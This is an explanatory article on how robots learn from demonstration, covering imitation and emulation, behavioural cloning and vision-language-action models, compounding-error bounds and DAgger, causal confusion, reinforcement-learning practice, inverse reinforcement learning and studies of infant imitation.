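# How robots learn plans, rules and norms from people and other agents

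## What a robot can learn from another agent

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which a robot learns a behaviour from another agent, usually a person, instead of from a program written for the task. A demonstration is a performance of the task that the robot observes or records. *Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People*, by Breazeal and Scassellati, reviews experiments from the 1990s in which one robot followed another through a maze, and others in which a robot stacked blocks after a person had stacked them elsewhere on the work surface.

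Researchers have two practical reasons for having robots learn from other agents. First, programming a robot takes a specialist, whereas almost anyone can show it how to wipe a table. Second, a robot that learns alone has to try a great many useless actions and, as Saunders, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn point out in *What is an Appropriate Theory of Imitation for a Robot Learner?*, may never find a solution that it could have copied from someone else.

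Biologists also study this kind of learning in animals, and call it social learning. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) defines it as learning from others rather than through direct experience. Roboticists adopted much of the biologists' vocabulary, along with some of the disagreements about it.

### Movements, results, rules and instructions

A pupil copying a movement in a dance class has to get the arm and the foot in the right place, but doesn't have to change anything else in the room. Biologists call this mimicry when the copier repeats the action without regard to what it achieves.

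Emulation means reaching the same result as a demonstrator by different means. For example, a driver who has watched a friend start a car with a key usually wants to copy the result, which is a running engine. In a car with a start button, the driver will press the button instead. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, reports that great apes given a task with objects tend to emulate, reaching the demonstrated goal by their own methods, while children copy the method closely. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* adds that later experiments made this contrast less clear.

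Researchers disagree about whether emulation requires understanding what the other agent wanted, since a learner could simply note the outcome and aim for it. The best evidence that learners do more than this is that 18-month-old children who watch someone try and fail to do something will complete the action themselves. *The direct perception hypothesis* treats this as a sign that they copy goals. The children cannot have copied the finished result, because they never saw it.

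An agent can also copy a rule, which psychologists call cognitive imitation. For example, someone who watches a colleague type a door code can remember either the places on the keypad or the digits. If the keypad shuffles its digits after every use, they need to remember the digits to open the door. Subiaul and colleagues tested cognitive imitation in monkeys, orangutans and preschool children with a touchscreen on which the subject had to touch several pictures in a set order. The pictures changed places from trial to trial, so subjects had to learn the order of the pictures rather than a sequence of hand movements.

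Lastly, a learner can follow an instruction without seeing anyone perform the task, as a visitor does on hearing "second left after the church". Instruction does not need human language. Honeybees use a dance to tell their hive-mates the way to distant nectar, which Gariépy and colleagues class as active instruction.

Researchers do not agree on which of these to call "imitation". Breazeal and Scassellati use the word only when the learner pursues the other agent's goal through a similar action, while many psychologists use it for the faithful reproduction of an action, regardless of how much the learner understands its purpose.

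### Five questions about imitation

Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Agent-Based Perspective on Imitation*, argued for treating imitation as the behaviour of an agent among other agents. This approach raises five questions: whom to imitate, when, what, how, and how to judge whether the attempt succeeded. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, say that most earlier robotics work had addressed only the "how", for one robot and one task. They blame this for results that transfer poorly to other machines.

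An example from Breazeal and Scassellati illustrates the questions. A man sets a glass jar down near a robot, rubs his hands together and starts to unscrew the lid. He stops to wipe his brow, glances at the robot, and goes on.

Whom a robot should imitate depends partly on the person and partly on the moment, because even a good model is not always doing something worth copying. In deciding when to imitate, the robot may have to weigh its need to recharge its battery against the chance that nobody will open a jar in front of it again. Deciding what to imitate is harder. A person opening a jar may twist a hand, glance at something and wipe their brow. The twist is part of the task and the glance is part of the teaching, but wiping the brow is part of neither, and nothing in the camera images marks the difference. Working out how to imitate means turning the sight of a human arm into commands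 for the robot's own motors, which gets harder the less its body resembles a human's.

The robot also needs a criterion for success. It might turn the lid but leave it on the jar, pull the lid off without twisting, or smash the jar. Each of these matches the man's performance in some respect, and choosing among them requires some idea of his goal.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, made this precise. Cut the model's performance into k stretches. In stretch i the model performs the actions tᵢ and ends in the state yᵢ, where a state covers both the body and its surroundings; the imitator performs sᵢ and ends in xᵢ. A measure d gives the mismatch for each stretch, and the total error is

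E = Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), summed from i = 1 to k.

If d ignores the states, a mimic has the lowest error, and it only needs to rotate the lid. If d ignores the actions and k = 1, only the final state counts, so a robot that pulled the lid off would score as well as one that unscrewed it. Whether smashing the jar scores well depends on whether d includes the state of the glass. The demonstration does not determine which d to use, so either an engineer chooses it or the robot has to work out from further evidence what the man cared about.

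Breazeal and Scassellati list simplifications that early builders commonly made: white objects on a black background, a single demonstrator who was always in view and always performing the right task, and one fixed criterion of success. They themselves assumed a teacher who wants the robot to learn and adjusts the lesson to it. Animals often learn without such help. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* recounts that young chimpanzees can take up to four years to learn to crack palm nuts by watching adults, who rarely correct them. A willing teacher seems a fair assumption for a robot in a private home, at least to begin with.

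### Teaching a robot to clear a table

A family might want its household robot to clear the table after meals by putting cups in the sink and waste paper in the bin. The robot must also not throw away anything that belongs to someone else without asking. On most evenings this last rule makes no visible difference, because the paper on the table is rubbish. It matters on the evening when the lodger has written a phone number on an old envelope and left it there.

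The family could teach by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, for instance with a joystick, while the robot records its camera images and motor movements. Or someone could hold the robot's arm and guide it from cup to sink, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. Both methods record a motion that this robot's body can make.

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, compared joystick control, guiding the arm by hand, and a third method in which the robot's gripper follows the teacher's hand through the air. Eight people taught a robot arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable. The arm then replayed each recording, normally at least three times. For the peg task, joystick recordings succeeded in 99.2% of replays and hand-guided ones in 88.0%. For the cable, joystick recordings succeeded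 in 53.1% and hand-guided ones in 58.1%, and a hand-guided demonstration took 24 seconds on average, against 65 with the joystick. All eight people found guiding the arm by hand easiest. With so few people, the differences in success are too small to support firm conclusions, though the difference in time is large. The study tested how well recordings replay, not which kind of demonstration would best train a robot to cope with a different arrangement of objects on the table.

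Teaching by video takes the least effort from the teacher, who clears the table as usual in front of a camera. Learning this way is harder for the robot because a human hand neither looks nor moves like a gripper. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives this difference as the reason simple imitation from video fails.

Speech can convey things that are awkward to act out, such as the abstract concepts, order in time and conditions that Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) name in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. "Not without asking" is one such condition, and it seems hard to demonstrate silently. But the robot has to connect words with what it senses and does, which roboticists call grounding. When somebody says "be careful with that", an example Lagomarsino and colleagues discuss, the robot has to work out which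 object "that" is and what being careful with it would involve.

The family can also wait until the robot makes a mistake and then correct it. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug to take it to the sink when someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" They point out that the robot can learn three things from this: the mug is Casey's, the robot should leave it alone, and Casey's ownership is the reason. Grabbing the robot's arm would convey the prohibition but not the reason, so the robot would learn nothing about Casey's other things.

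### Policy, plan, task rule and norm

A robot can store what it learns in several forms. One is a policy, a function that maps what the robot perceives, together with any instruction, to its next action. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a robot brings a book from a table to a sofa, and its trained policy keeps receiving new camera images and can adjust the robot's movements to them. A recording of earlier movements would instead send the arm to where the book lay last time.

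A plan is a sequence or hierarchy of steps that leads from a situation to a goal: go to the table, pick up the cup, go to the sink, put the cup down. If the robot also stores what each step requires and changes, it can recombine familiar steps for a new request. When Quartey adds a vase to a request to move a book, the planner arranges the same kinds of steps to move both, without a stored procedure for that pair. A plan can set the order of the steps while a policy carries out each one.

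A task rule is a condition for doing a particular task correctly. One task rule for clearing this table is that cups go to the sink, though the rule would be different in a house with a dishwasher. A norm is a standard, shared in a community, of what is required, permitted or forbidden in a given context. The ban on throwing away other people's belongings is a norm. The family did not invent it, and it also applies when the robot tidies a desk or empties a car. The task rule and the norm conflict over the lodger's envelope, because the task rule classes it as waste paper but the robot must ask before throwing away something that belongs to the lodger.

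### Why two robots that behave alike can differ

A representation is something inside the robot that stands for something outside it and that the robot's behaviour depends on. It may be a line that a person can read, such as the one Tan and colleagues gave their robot to forbid throwing away anything with an owner. It may also be a pattern of numbers in a neural network that nobody can read.

Suppose that during training the cups always stood on the left side of the table and the waste paper lay on the right. One robot learns the rule "things on the left go to the sink", and another learns "cups go to the sink". Both clear the table correctly until a guest sits on the other side and leaves a cup on the right, which the first robot puts in the bin. That robot had learned the wrong rule from the start, but nobody could tell during training because both rules led to the same actions. Subiaul's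 touchscreen test uses the same principle, moving the pictures around to distinguish memory for positions from memory for pictures. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn note that the structure of imitated behaviour can often reveal how the imitator represents what it observed. This requires a situation in which the candidate representations lead to different actions.

Such situations are rarer for the norm about property. If every piece of paper in training was rubbish, a robot that has learned "paper goes to the bin" behaves exactly like one that has learned "paper that nobody owns goes to the bin". More evenings of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Somebody has to leave an envelope that belongs to them on the table, or tell the robot that ownership matters. The family cannot always find out by inspecting the robot because, as Quartey observes, a learned policy may use such a condition internally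 without exposing it in a form that another part of the system can interpret.

Researchers take four approaches to this problem. The first is to copy the behaviour by training a policy on many recorded performances and expecting it to pick up whatever the task requires. The second is to infer the teacher's goal, so that the robot can reach it by another route. The third is to extract a plan from a demonstration, as explicit steps with conditions and effects that the robot can check and rearrange. The fourth is to tell the robot in language what a demonstration cannot show. Researchers disagree about what a robot has to represent, beyond the movements themselves, to act correctly in a situation that no one demonstrated.

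## Copying recorded behaviour

A recorded demonstration is a series of pairs, each containing the robot's camera and joint readings at one moment and the action the teacher made it take next. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action from the readings, so nobody has to write a rule for recognising a cup or a plan for clearing the table. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trace the method back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964 in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

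One reason to have robots copy recorded behaviour is that people can do many things they cannot describe. Someone who folds T-shirts well can show a neat fold, but its look is hard to express in language alone, as *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that grasping an object for a robot to copy is often simple, while designing a numerical score that would lead the robot to grasp well can be hard. It adds that training by copying is often much more stable than training by trial and error.

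One argument against building in rules is that an engineer who writes a plan or a rule must decide beforehand which features of a situation matter, and the robot cannot use any others. A policy trained on camera images can instead use anything the images show.

Suppose a teacher records n demonstrations of T steps each. At step t of demonstration i the robot receives the observation xᵢₜ and the teacher takes the action aᵢₜ. From a set Π of candidate policies, which in practice means all possible settings of one neural network, behavioural cloning picks the policy π that minimises

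L(π) = (1/nT) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[π(xᵢₜ) ≠ aᵢₜ].

The bracket counts 1 when the policy's action differs from the teacher's and 0 when they agree, so L is the share of recorded steps that the policy gets wrong. This works when the policy chooses among a few buttons, but joint angles almost never match exactly. For robot arms, engineers instead minimise the squared difference, or have the policy output probabilities and maximise Σ log π(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ), the log-probability of the teacher's actions. All of these formulas measure how well the policy matches the teacher, and none includes a goal.

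### How a vision-language-action model works

Most large policies that companies now train this way are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal command into robot movements. Ai and colleagues describe one example in detail, π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026.

Its builders started from Gemma 3, a model with about four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned to connect images with text. They attached a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, which takes the larger network's internal activity as input and produces movements. They trained the combined model on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people at work, and ordinary web tasks such as answering questions about pictures.

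A training example contains views from up to four cameras, a few earlier frames from each, the positions of the robot's joints, a text prompt, and the movement that followed. The movement comes as a "chunk" of 50 steps. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk lasts one second. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average of

log π(next 50 actions | recent observations, prompt),

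which is behavioural cloning with a chunk in place of a single action.

Teachers do the same thing in different ways. If half of them reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes through the bottle. π0.7 avoids averaging by using flow matching. Training mixes each recorded movement with random noise and has the network predict the difference between the noise and the movement. At run time, the action expert starts from pure noise and refines it in five rounds. The result tends to follow one of the recorded ways of moving.

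During operation, the robot generates a chunk from new images, carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and then generates another chunk from fresh images. It carries out 50 commands a second, so it generates a new chunk two or three times a second.

Some VLAs also produce words before they move. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe an earlier Physical Intelligence model that receives a command such as "make me an espresso", first predicts a subtask such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates a movement that depends on that phrase. Writing o for the observations, c for the command, s for the subtask and a for the movement, training in simplified form maximises

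log π(s | o, c) + log π(a | o, c, s).

The model updates the phrase less often than the movement. In π0.7, a second network supplies the subtask, or a person can talk the robot through a job by supplying each subtask. Another network can add a generated picture of what the cameras should show a few seconds later.

Subtask phrases come from labels that people attached to segments of the recordings. The model learns to predict the next label much as it learns to predict the next movement. Although the phrases look like steps in a plan, the design doesn't specify what a step requires or what it changes.

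Google DeepMind has a rival series, Gemini Robotics. The subtitle of *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes "thinking" among that model's advances, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists versions 2 and 2.5 after it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also lists two newer Google releases for robots, Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics (October 2026) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (November 2026).

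### How small errors compound

Behavioural cloning measures a policy's errors in situations the teacher encountered. When the robot acts on its own, its movements determine what it sees next. Suppose its gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and knocks a cup over. If the teacher never knocked one over, no recording shows a cup on its side, so the policy has little to base its next movement on. It may well make a second mistake, which takes the robot even further from the situations in the recordings.

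Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, used this to bound the number of mistakes. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at a step, averaged over the situations in the teacher's demonstrations, and let each mistaken step add a loss of at most 1.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the teacher would do, so it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations.
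2. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the policy's error rate at that step of the demonstrations.
3. In the worst case the robot never gets back to a familiar situation, and every remaining step goes wrong. There are at most T of these, so a first mistake at step t adds at most Tεₜ to the expected cost.
4. The εₜ average ε, so over T steps they add up to Tε. Summing the costs gives T × Tε = T²ε.

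If J is the expected total cost of a policy and π* is the teacher's policy, the result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

For a 100-step task and a policy that errs once in a thousand steps, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes per attempt. If the policy were just as accurate in every situation it got itself into, the expected number would be Tε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or one mistake in ten attempts. For a 200-step task, the figures are 40 and 0.2.

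The bound is loose because the first mistake comes, on average, about halfway through the task, leaving about 50 steps to go wrong instead of 100. The worst case here is therefore closer to five mistakes than ten, but it still grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the mistakes do grow that fast. More recordings of flawless performances help little in such cases, because they contain no examples of recovery.

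### Asking the teacher about the robot's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher first gives ordinary demonstrations, and the robot trains a policy on them. The robot then tries the task itself, and the teacher states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The robot adds these answers to the original data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. If the robot knocks over some cups, for example, the data will then include how the teacher would pick up a cup lying on its side.

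This changes what ε measures, because the training data now come from situations the robot itself reaches. The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can put things right within a few steps, u is a small number that does not depend on T, and mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the task. With u = 1, the 100-step example is back to 0.1, plus the constant. If the cup breaks, on the other hand, even the teacher cannot save the attempt. Then u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

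Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a very simple controller learned to steer from small images of the game. With plain behavioural cloning, extra laps from the expert brought no improvement because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

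In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings included no examples of getting unstuck. DAgger added such situations to the data. A third test, on recognising handwritten words letter by letter, showed a smaller gain, from 83.6% of letters correct to 85.5%. The program's earlier guesses affected only a small part of its input, so one error was less likely to cause another.

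Both games used simple learners, and one of the experts was a program that could handle thousands of queries. A person cannot easily say which motor commands they would have given to an arm that a policy is controlling. Amin and colleagues use a version that suits people better, in which an expert watches the robot and takes over by teleoperation when it goes wrong. They say that these interventions disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality, and do little to improve finer points such as speed.

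### Whether longer tasks must be harder to copy

For years, researchers took the T² bound to mean that copying from recordings alone was inherently worse than asking the teacher questions. Foster and colleagues argue that much of the gap came from the way researchers measured error in training. They studied behavioural cloning with the log-probability objective and, for a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, proved a bound of the form

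J(π*) − J(π) ≲ R · log|Π| / n.

J is a reward, so higher is better, and R is the largest total reward that an attempt can earn. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and ≲ leaves out constants. The bound does not depend directly on T, the number of steps. If an attempt earns one point for a clear table and nothing otherwise, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one, provided the policy is no more complicated. If every step earns a point, R equals T, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square.

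This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. They took the error rate per step as given and asked how much damage it could do, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations a learner needs and compared whole performances instead of single steps. Foster and colleagues' result depends on two assumptions, that the candidate policies include the teacher's own and that the robot uses the same policy at every step instead of learning a separate one for each. Under these assumptions, they also show that DAgger-style questioning cannot do better in general. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task. They still expect instability in practice, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain it.

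Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that copying can go much more wrong when actions vary continuously. The earlier guarantees assume that a learner can match the teacher's action exactly nearly all the time. That is feasible with chess moves or words, but an arm that should turn 30 degrees will turn 30.01. They construct control problems that should make copying easy, because small disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. They prove that, for every method that learns only from the recordings, an equally smooth and predictable policy can still have an error on the task that exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

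The proof uses two possible worlds with slightly different physics, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour is stable in its own world and unstable in the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell which world the robot is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitation. In the accompanying simulation, sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy.

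Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways around the problem. Two were already common practice: predicting chunks of movement instead of single actions, and using policies that generate movements from noise. Engineers had adopted noise-based policies mainly to handle teachers who do things in several ways. In the simulation, a noise-based policy drifted less than plain behavioural cloning, and predicting four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations also limit the errors, even for a simple policy. If the physics itself is unstable, however, some problems can't be solved by any method that only watches the expert.

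These results describe the worst case. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task. Whether a kitchen resembles the walker or the two worlds probably depends on the job. Small errors are likely to matter more when a robot balances a tray of glasses than when it drops paper into a bin.

### Copying the wrong cause

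A policy can also fail because it learned to respond to the wrong thing, like the robot that sorted cups from paper by which side of the table they were on. De Haan and colleagues describe two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road.

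Suppose a policy learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light, which comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on during nearly every moment of braking, so the rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's braking very accurately. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so if a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the car doesn't brake. The policy has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause. De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, and many researchers call it causal confusion.

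Recordings of behaviour can lead to this mistake because a person's action usually resembles the one just before it. Any trace of the previous action, on a dashboard or in earlier camera frames, therefore helps predict the next one. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to a policy's input in several standard control tasks and games. In Pong, they printed it as a small number on the screen. The policy with the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but it played the game worse.

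They also reproduce a driving result by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policy with the record predicted the demonstrations better, but it drove little more than half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, so choosing between them by accuracy on recorded data would have selected the worse driver.

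Recordings alone cannot, in general, reveal which features the teacher responded to, so every remedy needs additional information. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs. To find the right subset, they either ask the teacher about situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets, or let the network act on different subsets and compare the scores. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their previous action, and uses the engineer's knowledge that the previous action is the misleading clue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, since a driver who brakes for a pedestrian is presumably looking at the pedestrian.

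VLAs can make a similar mistake with commands. If a robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the scene alone predicts its movements, and the model can ignore the command. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 for this on a task much like clearing the family's table. In the training data, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub. The testers asked for the reverse, dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. Earlier models did poorly, while π0.7 followed the instruction much more often. The company has reduced this confusion in one familiar case, but the test cannot show which other regularities in the data the model still relies on.

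### Better data and practice

Supporters of copying can answer much of this without giving the robot an explicit plan. If a policy fails in situations the teacher never showed, training it on more situations, including bad ones, can help. Engineers often keep only the best demonstrations, because a policy trained on good and bad ones tends to imitate the mixture. Ai and colleagues instead kept the bad ones and labelled them. Each recording's prompt can include how long the attempt took, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. At run time, the prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

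Eight models learned to fold laundry in a test of whether the labels mattered. Four learned from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the human demonstrations respectively, with labels, and the other four learned from the same sets without labels. As worse demonstrations were added, performance kept improving with labels but could get worse without them. Another comparison suggests that variety matters more than volume. Removing the 20% of the data with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on several short, unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

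Robots can also improve by practising. Amin and colleagues note that a policy trained only by imitation can at best be as good as its demonstrations, and people driving a robot by teleoperation are often slow. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries a task and adjusts its behaviour according to a score, can produce better performance than the demonstrations. Their method, RECAP, first trains a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts one task many times. Experts correct some of the attempts, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

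A second network, the value function, learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. RECAP uses it to judge each stretch of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has got 70 steps closer in 50 steps, 20 more than predicted. This difference is the movement's "advantage". RECAP trains the policy on all of the attempts, good and bad, adding a line of text to show whether each movement's advantage was above a threshold. Expert corrections are automatically labelled as above it. When the robot works, the prompt always includes the above-threshold label.

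Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making a double espresso, folding varied laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. After practice, the model's successes per hour more than doubled for espresso and for the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, and its failure rate fell by about half or more. They also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours without a break. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning on physical robots to train them to handle objects.

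RECAP produces a specialist for each task. Ai and colleagues included the specialists' practice attempts, with quality labels, in the training data for π0.7. That single model roughly matched the specialists on the espresso, laundry and box tasks, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Leaving out either the practice data or the labels made it clearly worse. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or with robots that had never done the task. Ai and colleagues admit that the second range is hard to interpret, because the training data is so large that nobody can be sure a task is new. All of these results come from the company's own trials.

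They make a strong case that copying can produce skilled robots. But in the practice stage, a person also tells the robot which attempts succeeded, information the demonstrations did not contain. What the robot gets better at depends on that person's judgement. If the family marks an evening as a success whenever the table ends up clear, they will include an evening when the robot throws away the lodger's envelope, and practice will make the robot quicker at repeating that mistake.

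## Inferring the goal behind what was shown

Researchers who favour goal inference want the robot to work out from the demonstrations what counts as success, instead of having people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In their view, a parent who carries cups to the sink reveals a goal as well as an arm movement, and the robot should learn the goal.

A robot that knows the goal can plan a route around a chair that blocks the usual way to the sink. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where following an expert's exact path would fail because the traffic is different each time. They argue that a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, is the most compact and transferable description of a task. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) criticize inverse reinforcement learning in *Occam's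 razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but they agree that learning a reward is often preferable to imitation when a machine has to outperform people or work in new surroundings.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) presented three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

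Suppose the teacher takes action a* in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward, according to some candidate reward function, of taking action a now and then carrying on as the teacher does. The candidate explains the teacher's behaviour if

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every alternative action a.

A reward function that gives zero points for everything always meets this condition, because both sides are then zero. Many other reward functions meet it too. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the teacher's behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin.

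Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from a teacher without settling which reward function is the true one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

For the table, φ₁ might be the number of things on it, φ₂ the number of cups in the sink, and φ₃ the number of broken cups. An engineer chooses the features, and the teacher's behaviour provides evidence about the weights w. Let μ(π) list how much of each feature a policy π collects on average over a whole attempt, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then w·μ(π), so a robot that collects the same amounts as the teacher earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm has four steps:

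1. Start with any policy and work out its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the teacher on the teacher's unknown reward function. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The reward weights it finds may still differ from the teacher's.

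Real teachers are also inconsistent, and no single useful reward function may make everything they do optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat good behaviour as likely instead of certain. In their model, the probability that a teacher takes a particular path is

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions would match the teacher's average feature totals. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

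Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It learned how much the drivers disliked different kinds of road and turn, and then predicted their routes on trips that were not in its training data. On average, 78.8% of the distance matched the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a program that always predicted the fastest route. An earlier kind of inverse reinforcement learning reached 77.7%, so the new formula accounted for only a small part of the gain.

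### Two explanations for a trip to the sink

The exponential formula lets a robot draw conclusions from very little behaviour. Suppose a parent handling a cup may only want the table empty, or may want cups in the sink, and the robot starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.5. The sink is across the room, so a trip there loses 3 points, while a trip to the nearby bin loses 1.

Either trip clears the cup from the table, so a parent who only wants the table empty has nothing to weigh but the costs:

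P(sink | table empty) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.12.

Now suppose that a parent who wants cups in the sink gains 10 points by putting one there. The trip is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 points, and the probability of choosing the sink is e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁻¹), or more than 0.999. When the robot sees the parent walk to the sink, Bayes' rule gives

P(cups in the sink | sink) ≈ (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.89.

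A second trip raises this to 0.99. The robot learns so quickly because it starts with a short list of explanations and the cost of each action. But if the bin stood in the garden and a trip there cost 5, even a parent who only wanted the table empty would choose the sink with probability 0.88, so one trip to the sink would raise the probability of "cups in the sink" only from 0.5 to 0.53.

The robot might also consider a third explanation, that cups go in the sink unless someone is still drinking. If everyone had finished their drinks on every evening it watched, this explanation predicts the same behaviour as "cups in the sink". If each explanation starts with a probability of one third, a single trip to the sink lowers "table empty" to 0.06 and raises the other two to 0.47 each. More evenings like these can't separate those two, just as they couldn't reveal the norm about the lodger's envelope.

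### Whether children copy goals

Some psychologists believe that babies also take a demonstrator's circumstances into account. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király had infants watch an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their foreheads to press the lamp, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

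Their explanation resembles the example of the bin in the garden. An adult who could have used her hands must have had some reason to use her head, so her method may be worth copying. But if her hands were busy, she had little choice, and her using her head is little evidence of what works best. However, the experiment involved only 27 infants, and all of them also pressed the lamp with their hands.

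Other researchers explain the difference without assuming that infants reason about goals. *Rationality or Resonance?* (Sperotto, 2012) contrasts the original account with one by Paulus and colleagues (2011), in which watching an action activates plans for movements the infant can already make. A baby needs to lean on its hands to bend forward, so it can match its own movement more easily to that of an adult whose hands are on the table than to that of an adult wrapped in a blanket.

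Beisert and colleagues suspected that the blanket simply distracted the infants, so they repeated the experiment but first gave the infants five minutes to get used to seeing the adult in it. According to the Max Planck Society, about 70% then copied the head movement even though the adult's hands were busy. If infants had been reasoning about her hands, more time to look at the blanket should not have made them copy more. This is good evidence against the original explanation, although it comes from one task at one age.

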